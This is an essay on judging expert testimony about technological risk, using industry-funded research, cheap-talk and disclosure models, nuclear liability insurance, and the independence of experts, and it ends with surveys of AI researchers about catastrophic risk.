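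*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), an updated Cochrane review, drew on 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by sponsor. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their results.

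The usual checks on quality don't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions. A reader who checks only whether a trial was well run will miss most of these.

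Bero, the senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, which is stronger than the review supports. She and her co-authors rated the evidence on favourable results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. There is also a problem that better data of the same kind wouldn't solve. Suppose independent studies reach favourable conclusions 60% of the time and company studies 80% of the time, which gives a ratio close to the one in the review. This could happen in two quite different ways:

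- Both groups test drugs of which half work. Independent studies favour 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, while company studies favour 95% and 65%. A favourable company study is then much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 3.
- Companies are just as accurate as independent researchers, but five-sixths of the drugs they test work. A favourable company study is then exactly as good as an independent one.

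Studies of passive smoking avoid this difficulty because all the reviewers were judging the same hazard. Drug trials avoid it only if someone compares trials of the same drug and later learns whether the drug works.

The gap also varies by type of research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). But highly cited trials are an unusual sample, because doctors have more reason to cite trials of treatments that work. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* covers studies that pool trials to compare several treatments. Company-funded studies were more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor, although their estimates of the drugs' effects weren't significantly larger. This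 suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers describe their results. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma*, which looks at an injection for arthritic knees, finds no link between industry ties and conclusions.

### What toxicologists believe

Anonymous opinions come closer to what experts think than published conclusions, which may reflect what a sponsor allows into print. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology* summarizes their survey of 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology, published in full in 1992 (as Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic). Toxicologists who worked for industry thought chemicals were less harmful than those in universities and government did.

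The industry toxicologists were also somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests predict effects on people. But when told that a test had produced evidence of cancer, they tended to be less confident than the others. Someone who simply thinks well of animal tests should trust them whatever the result, so the reversal looks like motivated reasoning.

Another possible explanation is that toxicologists in industry more often had in mind the very large doses given to animals in cancer tests, which many toxicologists think make the results misleading. In *Evaluating Chemical Risks*, Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues (1996) surveyed the British Toxicology Society and found that 85.5% of respondents agreed that such tests overestimate human risk because some of the effects occur only at high doses.

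The British survey again found more favourable attitudes to chemicals in industry than in universities, but only 312 of the society's 857 members replied. Women also gave higher risk ratings than men for 27 of 29 hazards, so if industry employed a larger share of men, that would explain some of the difference between employers. In Canada, *Intuitive toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) found that even technical judgements varied with employer, sex and general outlook on society. None of the surveys followed people as they changed jobs, so they can't show whether working in industry changed people's opinions or people who already held those opinions chose to work there. They also don't show which group was right about chemicals.

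### Does it help to disclose a stake?

The usual remedy is to make experts disclose who pays them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Students briefly saw jars of coins from a distance and earned more for estimating their value accurately. Other students, who could examine the jars closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The experimenters told some estimators about this conflict of interest and hid it from others.

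Advisers who earned more for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those whose conflict the estimators knew about suggested about $24. The experimenters had assigned the roles, so selection can't explain the difference, and the stake must have changed the advice.

The estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 when the conflict was hidden, and they made larger errors and earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

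The students were advising strangers about coins and had no reputation to lose, and the estimators couldn't get a second opinion, so disclosure may work better in public life. But the experiment shows why it can fail. A journalist who learns that the engineer owns shares knows which way to adjust but not by how much, and the engineer may also react to the disclosure.

Disclosures can also leave out the most important facts. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a scientist who had concluded that passive smoking was an independent risk factor for sudden infant death. Philip Morris executives persuaded him to write instead that its role was "less well established". He disclosed the company's funding, but readers couldn't tell how much the company had shaped the article. Some researchers don't regard funding as a conflict. In *Is Meat Industry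 Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, only 33 of the 63 studies that declared money from the meat industry also declared a conflict of interest.

### Is it a fallacy to discount for a stake?

An ad hominem argument attacks a person instead of their argument, and logic textbooks often list it as a fallacy. If the engineer publishes a calculation that anyone can check, her shares don't affect whether it is correct. But the journalist is relying on the engineer's word, so facts about the engineer are part of the evidence. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he loses his reason to believe the descriptions, and he commits no fallacy by doubting them.

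Critics commit a fallacy if they treat an expert's stake as proof that a statement is false, and they are also wrong to use it to dismiss evidence they could examine.

A dispute over a 2003 study shows how criticism of researchers' interests gets mixed up with criticism of their evidence. James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat had used data from the American Cancer Society and reported no significant link between passive smoking and deaths from tobacco-related diseases. The society called their work a tobacco industry study. Enstrom, in *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, replies that the industry had no part in conducting, writing or publishing it. Researchers who searched tobacco company documents later found that Enstrom and Kabat's disclosure had met the journal's rules but hadn't fully described their ties to the industry. Those ties are a good reason for a layperson to be wary.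 But the society also said that the data couldn't give reliable results on passive smoking, and the strength of that objection doesn't depend on who funded the study.

An expert's stake in a technology is a reason to check the evidence when it is available. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, includes studies funded by tobacco and vaping companies. The reviewers repeated their analysis without those studies and reached the same conclusions, so they did not have to decide whether the companies' scientists were honest.

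### Can inside knowledge make up for bias?

The engineer could fairly reply that outsiders know much less about her reactor than she does. Whether her extra knowledge outweighs her bias depends on how large each is. The chance that she warns about a dangerous reactor is the chance that she notices the flaw multiplied by the chance that she then takes it seriously and says so. In the original example, she notices half the flaws and reports 40% of those, so she warns about 20% of dangerous reactors.

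More knowledge would help her only up to a point. If she noticed every flaw but reported only 40% of them, she would warn about 40% of dangerous reactors. An outsider who reported everything he found could match her by finding 40% of the flaws, provided he raised no more false alarms than she did. But if she noticed 90% of flaws and reported 90% of those, she would warn about 81% of dangerous reactors, and few outsiders could do as well. The objection is therefore a good one when the bias is mild and the subject is hard to learn from outside. The results for drug studies are compatible with a mild bias.

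Philip Morris had unpublished evidence about the toxicity of secondhand smoke. Its public reassurances were still a less reliable guide to the risk than its critics' statements, even though the company knew more than they did.

Mizrahi goes further, arguing that nobody has justified treating expert opinion as evidence at all, since experts often judge uncertain questions no better than novices and share their biases. This is too sweeping, because an expert can have the same biases as a novice and still have much better information. Of the 75 reviews by unaffiliated authors, 65 were right not to call passive smoking harmless.

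### The critics' stakes

Bero's research on the tobacco industry also had sponsors, the American Cancer Society and the University of California's Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program. She writes that public health groups tend to emphasize harm, just as companies tend to play it down. Most known cases of manipulated research involve companies, she adds, partly because companies can afford expensive campaigns and partly because lawsuits forced tobacco and asbestos firms to release their internal papers. Few campaign groups have had to release theirs, so nobody knows how their conduct would compare.

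One of Bero's own arguments needs the scrutiny she gives to the industry's. Tobacco companies complained that journals prefer studies with statistically significant results, which would make passive smoking look more dangerous than it is. Bero calls the complaint invalid because about 20% of the published, peer-reviewed articles on passive smoking reported results that weren't significant. But that figure doesn't show how many such results were never published. She also reports that studies without significant results took about two years longer to be published, so at any given time the published research would have looked somewhat more alarming than all the completed research.

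## Cheap talk, costly acts and silence

A speaker with a stake may want people to believe a reassurance even when it is false. Economists have studied how much a listener can still learn from such a speaker when each understands the other's motives. This depends mostly on what the speaker would want if the news were bad, and on whether she would lose anything by sending a false message.

### When words alone can inform

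Suppose a company knows whether its reactor is safe, and a regulator who puts the chance of danger at 20% has to approve or refuse it. The company can say anything without penalty, and the regulator cannot check. Economists call such a message cheap talk. If the company wants approval in either case, she learns nothing from its message, because it would say whatever made approval more likely even if the reactor were dangerous. She still puts the chance of danger at 20%.

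Now suppose approval is worth $300 million to the company, but an accident would cost it $1 billion. The company wants approval only if the reactor is safe, so it has no reason to lie. The regulator can therefore believe it, even if the company is no more honest than before.

Most speakers share only some of their listeners' aims. Imagine 100 reactors, of which 60 have a 0.1% chance of a serious accident, 25 have a 0.5% chance, 10 have a 3% chance and 5 have a 20% chance. The regulator wants to approve those below 1%. The companies would bear only some of the harm, so they want approval for anything below 5%. They will call 95 of the reactors safe, and the average risk among those is about 0.5%, so the regulator should approve them. Without the companies' word, she would face an average risk of about 1.5% across all 100 and should refuse them all. Their word is useful because it rules out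 the five worst reactors, but it also leads her to approve ten that she would refuse if she knew their risk. She would learn nothing more from a precise claim such as "the risk is 0.1%", because a company with a 3% reactor would make it too.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a speaker who knows a quantity that can lie anywhere in a range. They proved that when neither the speaker nor the listener can gain by changing their behaviour, the speaker reveals only which part of the range the quantity is in. The closer their preferences, the more the listener can learn. An engineer who lives next to the reactor with her children therefore deserves more attention than a shareholder abroad, even if both say only "it is safe".

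### Results that a company could publish

Cheap talk is one of two standard assumptions in theories of communication. The other is that people can withhold information but cannot lie about it (*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*). This second assumption is roughly true of a test result that anyone can verify. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a buyer can easily check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An expert's statement that a technology is safe is closer to the doctor's claim.

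Grossman asks what a buyer should think when a seller could prove something and doesn't. In his example, a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples. He doesn't have to label it, but any label must be true. If he writes "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, she should conclude that the box is empty.

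The same reasoning works for a safety test with scores from 1 to 5, all equally likely. A company that scores 5 will publish, because otherwise people will take it for average. The remaining companies score between 1 and 4, with an average of 2.5, so those with a 3 or 4 will publish as well. A company with a 2 will then publish to avoid being taken for worse. Economists call this process unravelling. In the end only a company with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing, so buyers can infer its score from its silence, even if they have never dealt with it before.

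Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model in which a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and can hide any of them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman can therefore do no better than disclose everything. A reactor company that could show good evidence and doesn't should lose credibility for the same reason. So should a campaigner who says the river beside the reactor is radioactive, owns the equipment to measure it and publishes no readings.

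But silence is often less damning than this, because the argument depends on conditions that may not hold. One is that proof costs little. Suppose each point on the safety test is worth $10 million to the company and publication costs $18 million. A company that scores 5 gains $20 million by no longer being taken for the average of 3, so it publishes. The remaining silent companies average 2.5, so a company that scores 4 would gain only $15 million by publishing. It stays silent, and the unravelling stops. Trade secrets have the same effect, since a company may lose more by showing its design to competitors than it gains in trust. That excuse is weaker if the company could show the design to an inspector who has promised to keep it secret.

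Listeners must also know that the evidence exists. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller who knows his product is bad keeps quiet, and buyers cannot tell him from one who has learned nothing. Suppose a test, when it works, shows for certain whether a reactor is dangerous, and companies publish only good results. If everyone knows that the test worked, silence proves danger. If the test works 90% of the time, silence should raise the journalist's credence in danger from 20% to 71%, but only to 33% if it works half the time. Milgrom pointed out that his result requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which few companies could prove.

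Even a company with nothing to hide has to choose what to show, because it can't make people read four hundred pages. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few results, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. The buyer should assume that each omitted result is no better than the worst one he was shown. Five excellent test results in a brochure are therefore weak evidence if the company ran fifty tests, but rather strong evidence if it ran six.

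### Statements against interest

People often trust a statement more if it harms the speaker. American courts apply the same idea to hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof of what it asserts. Courts usually exclude hearsay, but the Federal Rules of Evidence allow it if the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to their finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

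In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this exception. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in Reginald Harris's rental car. Harris admitted carrying it but said it belonged to Williamson, and later refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that damage the speaker. Mixing falsehood with damaging truths is an effective way to lie, and Harris might have hoped for a shorter sentence by blaming someone more important. Similarly, when an engineer admits that a pump leaks but says the concrete shell will hold, the first statement goes against her interest and the second serves it. Her frankness about the pump shouldn't by itself make anyone more confident about the shell.

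Four of the justices would have excluded everything Harris said. The police had caught him with the drugs, so a denial would probably have failed and admitting guilt did him little further harm. A company that admits a fault the day before a regulator is due to publish it is in much the same position.

A statement against interest isn't automatically strong evidence. In the original example, the engineer's warning raised the journalist's credence in danger to 50%, while the inspector's raised it to 80%. The engineer's warning was weaker because she was as likely as the inspector to give a false alarm but much less likely to give a true one. If her stake made her so careful that she warned of danger at only 0.5% of safe reactors but still at 20% of dangerous ones, her warning would have a likelihood ratio of 40 and would raise the journalist's credence to 91%.

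In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a rational decision maker may do best to consult a biased adviser, even if the biased advice is no easier to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. A minister who badly wants the reactor's electricity might cancel the reactor only if she is more than 85% sure that it is dangerous. The inspector's warning would make her only 80% sure, so it wouldn't change her decision, but the careful engineer's warning would. A minister who would cancel if she were 30% sure should ask the inspector, who warns about four times as many dangerous reactors as the engineer does.

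People seem to underrate surprising advice. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, asked 201 Americans to guess the colour of a ball drawn from an urn after consulting an expert. Each expert favoured one colour. Some experts knew the ball's colour and reported it truthfully, while the rest always named the colour they favoured, so if an expert who favoured blue said red, the ball was certainly red. Participants followed that advice only 83% of the time, compared with about 97% for advice that agreed with their starting belief. Their reported beliefs also moved too little after advice that went against an expert's bias and too much after advice that fitted it. Participants chose which expert to hear, which makes these figures harder to interpret. Some caution about surprising advice is also sensible outside the laboratory, because a real engineer can give a false warning by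 mistake or out of anger at her employer.

The same logic applies to reassurances from unlikely people. President Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, opened relations with communist China. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) explains why such a leader can win support for a policy when its natural supporters can't. Politicians know more than voters about whether a policy suits the circumstances, but voters suspect them of proposing what they wanted anyway. Voters have less reason to suspect a hawk who proposes peace. *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China* (Cowen and Sutter, 1998) makes a similar argument and adds that it applies to questions of fact, on which everyone could in principle agree, but not to disputes over values.

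In a 1995 draft by Cukierman and Tommasi, a leader's preferred policy depends on circumstances, known political leanings and changes within the party that voters cannot see. If leaders simply proposed what they wanted, and the hidden changes varied as much as circumstances did, voters should attribute only half of any surprise in a proposal to circumstances. Likewise, when a lifelong critic of nuclear power declares a reactor safe, listeners should ask why she changed her position. She might have studied the design, or she might have decided that climate change matters more than a small risk of an accident, in which case her statement is little evidence about the reactor itself.

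### Putting money behind a claim

A company can back up its reassurance with a costly signal, which is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not believe the claim. A promise to pay for accidents may be one. Suppose a reactor is worth $300 million to its maker and an accident would do $10 billion of harm. If the company had to pay for all of the harm, it would go ahead only if it thought the chance of an accident was below 3%. Accepting full liability therefore gives the regulator evidence that the company believes the risk is that low. The company could still be wrong, because it would accept liability just as readily if it had overlooked a flaw in the reactor.

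The promise is also worth no more than the company can pay. If the company has only $500 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, and it would gain on average from going ahead even if it thought the chance of an accident was 50%. The same promise is therefore much better evidence from a rich company than from a small one.

In Grossman's model of warranties, if a full warranty would leave buyers just as well off when a product fails, even the maker of a bad product will offer one, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality. Buyers then can't judge the product by its warranty, but they no longer need to. This works for a washing machine but not for a reactor, because no payment makes up for a death.

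Insurance can be informative too, but it matters who is buying and who is selling. Milgrom notes that in standard models of insurance, the people most likely to suffer a loss buy the most cover. If a company suddenly doubles its accident insurance, it may know something the public doesn't. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the danger, so a low premium is a kind of reassurance from an outsider.

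A company that knows its reactor has a flaw takes a risk by inviting inspectors, because an inspector who catches 80% of flaws would probably find it. An invitation is therefore some evidence that the company knows of no flaw, and the inspector's report is further evidence about the reactor itself. The invitation is much weaker evidence if the company chooses what the inspector sees or can stop him from publishing.

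### Nuclear insurance and the Price-Anderson Act

In the 1950s the United States government wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Industry spokesmen told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, but that companies would leave the field unless Congress limited their liability. Insurers pooled their money but would cover only $60 million per reactor, while a 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst accident could do $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. It required operators of large reactors to buy the available private insurance, added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million.

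Insurers' refusal to cover nuclear reactors in full is weak evidence about the probability of an accident. Opponents of nuclear power have long argued that insurers would have offered full cover if reactors were as safe as their makers said. Defenders reply that insurers had almost no accident records to work from and could not risk all their capital on a single event, however improbable. The arithmetic supports the defenders' point about capital. At one chance in a million per year, $7 billion of damage costs an average of only $7,000 a year, but a single claim would have bankrupted a pool with $60 million. Insurers would therefore have refused full cover whether they thought the risk was one in a million or one in ten thousand. Their refusal is better evidence that the worst case was very large and that nobody could estimate its probability with confidence. The premium for the first $60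 million would have been more informative about the risk than the limit was.

Any company would like free protection, whatever it believes about the risk, so the companies' demand for it is less damaging than it looks, even though they knew their reactors best. Their threat to leave was cheap talk, since they would gain if Congress believed it. Congress granted the protection and so never tested the threat.

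The Act also made later behaviour harder to interpret. Before it, a company that built a reactor risked everything it owned, so the decision to build was some evidence of confidence. Afterwards, the company faced no claims beyond the cap, and its decision no longer showed what it thought about the worst accidents. Since 1975 operators have had to contribute after a serious accident at any American reactor, which gives each of them a reason to worry about the others' safety. Private cover rose from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million per site by 2024, but the 1957 figure is worth about $670 million in 2024 dollars, so insurers are not risking more in real terms despite decades of experience.

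### Insurers and AI

Some insurers have begun to limit their cover for AI. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. Since January 2026, optional wording from Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, has let them exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Other insurers have begun to offer cover for AI. In 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London started covering losses from faulty AI tools through a start-up called Armilla.

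These decisions can be read in the same two ways as the nuclear ones. Thousands of businesses may use the same AI model, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once, and an insurer might avoid that risk even if each claim were improbable. Insurers also often remove a new risk from general policies when they want to price it separately. Most of the claims they have in mind are ordinary, such as those arising when a chatbot gives a customer false information. The exclusions are evidence that insurers find these losses hard to price, but they are almost no evidence about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because no insurer would expect to pay claims after the worst outcomes people fear.

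### When silence is evidence

If a reactor were dangerous, someone who worked on it might have said so. The more likely such a warning would have been, the more its absence should reassure a listener. Under a sensible rule in American evidence law, a missing entry in a company's records can help prove that an event never happened, but only if the company regularly recorded such events and nothing suggests that the records are untrustworthy. For a missing public record, someone must also have searched diligently.

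The engineer's silence is no stronger evidence of safety than her reassurance was, and it lowers the journalist's credence in danger only from 20% to 17%. If five engineers like her worked on the reactor, and each would notice flaws and speak up independently of the others, silence from all five would lower it to about 10%. If all five relied on the same faulty test, their silence would be little stronger evidence than hers alone.

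Now suppose the company sues or dismisses anyone who speaks out, so that each engineer would warn about only 2% of dangerous reactors and 0.1% of safe ones. Silence from all five leaves the journalist at about 19%, almost where she started. A warning becomes much stronger evidence, because an engineer is unlikely to risk her career over a vague suspicion. One warning would raise the journalist's credence to 83%, compared with 50% when speaking was safe, but she will rarely hear one. For the same reason, it matters whether employees of AI companies can speak freely.

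Silence is stronger evidence of safety when it comes from people who have a reason to speak. A rival manufacturer would profit from exposing a flaw in a reactor, and a campaigner against it would be glad to publicize one. If they have had full access to the design for years and have raised no complaint, their silence is real evidence that the reactor is safe, but it is weak evidence if they have seen only promotional material.

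A company that wants people to take comfort from its engineers' silence can release them from their secrecy agreements, at least on matters of safety, and promise in writing not to punish them for speaking. The company would risk little by doing this if the engineers had nothing alarming to say. If it refuses, a listener can reason as Grossman's apple buyer did, while allowing for the chance that the company is only protecting its trade secrets.

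## Which experts know about the danger, and what their agreement shows

An engineer who is free to speak and has nothing to gain may still be an unreliable source on danger, because her expertise may not cover it. A reactor's designer knows how to make it run, but knowing how it might fail is a different skill, and so is estimating the probability of a failure that has never happened.

### Building, breaking and forecasting

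A designer of cooling pumps spends her career learning what keeps water moving. An accident specialist spends his on valves that stuck and alarms that operators ignored. He needs to know how the pumps work, but she can build excellent ones without knowing much about past accidents. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field (2025) quotes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, makes the same point about software: a developer isn't necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

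Forecasting is a third skill. One test of it is whether, over many forecasts, the events a person called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time. An accident specialist who can picture twenty ways for a reactor to fail may overestimate how likely each one is, while a designer who knows the safeguard against each may underestimate it. A good forecaster might estimate the probabilities better than either, but only after someone has described the possible failures to him.

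The right expert depends on the claim. Builders are well placed to judge whether a machine can be built, though they may be no better than others at predicting when. People who study failures are the right experts on whether the finished machine will cause serious harm, and a builder who answers that question may be speaking outside her field.

### Experts outside their fields

Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is about the epistemic trespassers with whom Levy compared novices. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who won two Nobel prizes and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the claim and found that the vitamin didn't have the effects he described. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and vitamin C manufacturers helped pay for his campaign.

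Pauling's mistake is easy to recognize because chemistry and medicine have different names. Ballantyne thinks trespassing is usually harder to notice. He calls questions hybridized when they need evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs, for example, requires combining palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography.

Judging the danger of a new technology usually requires knowledge from several fields. The chance of a reactor accident depends on metals, earthquakes and tired operators. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on how AI systems learn, but also on computer security and on how companies and governments behave. A machine learning researcher who calls the danger either negligible or overwhelming may therefore be making judgments in several fields outside their own.

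Ballantyne accepts that people may investigate a subject they haven't mastered, but he objects to their holding confident opinions about it. He praises the philosopher Al Mele for learning enough neuroscience to assess scientists' claims that free will is an illusion. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that experts who trespass on other fields have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized, but that they must also know when and to whom they should defer. A mathematician who has never seen a reactor can find a real mistake in the engineer's arithmetic, but she would be unwise to estimate the accident risk without asking someone who knows reactors.

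If nobody has mastered every relevant field, pointing out that an expert is speaking outside their own field can't show which side is right. It is a reason to give less weight to confident experts on both sides, and more to those who can say which parts of the question they have studied.

### The certainty trough

*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) describes uncertainty about a technology as high among the people who produce the knowledge about it, low among those one step away who use or manage it, and high again among outsiders who distrust it. The trough is the low point in the middle. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had earlier studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, calls it an oversimplification to expect the people closest to a technology to have the most confidence in it.

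An engineer who ran a test remembers that a sensor failed and a run had to be repeated, while the sales director sees only a report that the test passed. If the pattern holds for the reactor, the company's managers and investors will sound more certain of its safety than the engineers whose results they quote. Similarly, a campaigner warning of danger may cite a measurement with more confidence than the scientist who made it.

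The trough concerns certainty, which is different from optimism. An engineer who doubts that a missile will land within a hundred metres of its target may be sure that it won't explode on the launch pad. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) say in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that their survey supports a similar idea, that people closest to AI are less certain about it. But they compare researchers with the public, and university researchers with those in companies. They don't compare the people who build AI systems with people one step away. They also find that 87% of researchers think AI's benefits balance or outweigh its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official survey. That suggests researchers are more optimistic, but it doesn't show who is more certain.

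### When a second expert adds nothing

If one expert's reassurance is weak evidence, it is tempting to look for a hundred. Goldman proved that the other ninety-nine may add nothing. His proof uses the likelihood ratio. For two reassurances, the ratio is

ratio for the first expert × (chance that the second agrees with the first if the reactor is dangerous ÷ chance that the second agrees if it is safe)

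A devoted follower agrees with the leader every time, so the fraction in brackets is 1 divided by 1, and his opinion leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio also stays the same if a follower agrees with the leader only 40% of the time, as long as he does so at that rate whether the reactor is dangerous or safe. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

The inspector from earlier calls 95% of safe reactors safe and 20% of dangerous ones, and his reassurance lowers the journalist's credence in danger from 20% to 5%. A colleague then also says that the reactor is safe. What this adds depends on how she reached her opinion:

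| How the colleague reached her opinion | Journalist's credence in danger |
|---|---|
| She signs whatever he signs | 5% |
| She checks his report, would reject it for half of the dangerous reactors he missed, and accepts it for 95% of safe ones | 2.7% |
| She inspects the reactor separately and is as reliable as he is | 1.1% |

In the last case the two experts are conditionally independent, which means only the truth about the reactor makes them agree. Goldman doesn't require this much. The colleague who checks the report relies on the inspector for most of what she knows, but her agreement is still evidence because she might have caught a mistake.

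A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Suppose the inspector and ninety-nine followers call the reactor safe, while two other inspectors of equal skill examine it independently and warn that it is dangerous. The journalist's credence in danger should rise to 93%, even though the vote is 100 to 2 for safety.

Experts can fail to be independent without copying anyone. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines that Dawn can tell a chick's sex from its head movements, while millions of other people use its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says female and the millions say male, an onlooker should think the two answers equally likely. Once he has heard from one person who uses the strut, he can predict what all the others will say, so he learns nothing more from their agreement. Similarly, if a thousand safety analysts put the same data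 into the same accident model, a journalist should count their answers as one opinion.

### Coady's defence of numbers

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) accepts that it is often a bad idea to side with whichever view has more experts behind it, but argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. A person who repeats an expert's opinion has also chosen which expert to repeat. Alves and Posselt explain this in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record believe her when she predicts a cold day, a stranger has more reason to believe her too, because those people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather.

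Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the claim that people are warming the planet, they would be well qualified to judge which colleagues to trust, so a layperson would still have good reason to side with the majority.

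A change to the reactor example shows how much meta-expertise can matter. The journalist now thinks there is an even chance that the inspector is incompetent. An incompetent inspector calls 95% of reactors safe, whatever their condition, so his reassurance lowers her credence in danger only from 20% to 13%. An engineer who knows nothing about this reactor then endorses his verdict. The engineer backs 90% of competent inspectors and 10% of incompetent ones, so her endorsement lowers the journalist's credence to 7%.

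Goldman's arithmetic is still correct, because this engineer doesn't meet his condition. Competent inspectors give fewer false reassurances, so someone who can judge inspectors' competence is less likely to endorse a false reassurance than a true one. Coady shows that many people who look like mere followers are not. But his argument gives less support to relying on large numbers than it may seem to. If a hundred people trust the inspector because they all read the same reference from his employer, the journalist should count the reference once.

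### Petitions and head counts

A petition shows how many people signed it, but usually not how many declined. Suppose 500 of a field's 10,000 specialists would sign a warning if the technology were safe, and 3,000 would sign if it were dangerous. The organizers publish after collecting 300 signatures, which they could have done in either case, so the petition is no evidence of danger, even if each signer thought hard about it. If they had asked all 10,000 specialists and reported how many signed, the result would have been very informative. A letter of reassurance with 300 signatures has the same weakness.

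More than 300 AI scientists signed a statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures disprove the claim that no serious scientist is worried. They don't show what share of the field is worried or how worried the signers are, since someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%.

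Counting famous names is even less reliable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that three scientists shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the research behind modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio now warn about superintelligence, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. If either Hinton or Bengio changed his mind, the two-to-one majority would reverse. They also won the award for making neural networks work, which shows expertise in building them rather than in assessing their risks.

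### What surveys of AI researchers measure

A survey counts both sides, so it should be better evidence than a petition. But most researchers don't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. If 30% of a field is worried and worried people are twice as likely to reply, the survey will show 46% worried. If they are half as likely to reply, it will show 18%.

The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey by the research organization AI Impacts, in which half of 2,778 researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several objections. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined after reading the questions. He objected that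 some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, and he doubted that most respondents had carefully analysed the risk. AI Impacts had also received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

That is the kind of stake campaigners have, and a good reason to read the questions closely, but it doesn't change what people answered. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers consider the risk a real concern. The 5% figure is decent evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but much weaker evidence that the risk is about 5%.

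O'Donovan and colleagues avoided asking researchers for probabilities, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In June and July 2024, they invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take a survey. Recipients started 7,595 surveys, and the team analysed 4,260 completed ones, about 4% of those invited. The team sorted by hand 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% were about existential risk, and another 4.0% were about keeping AI under control or aligned with human values. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or jobs (7.1%).

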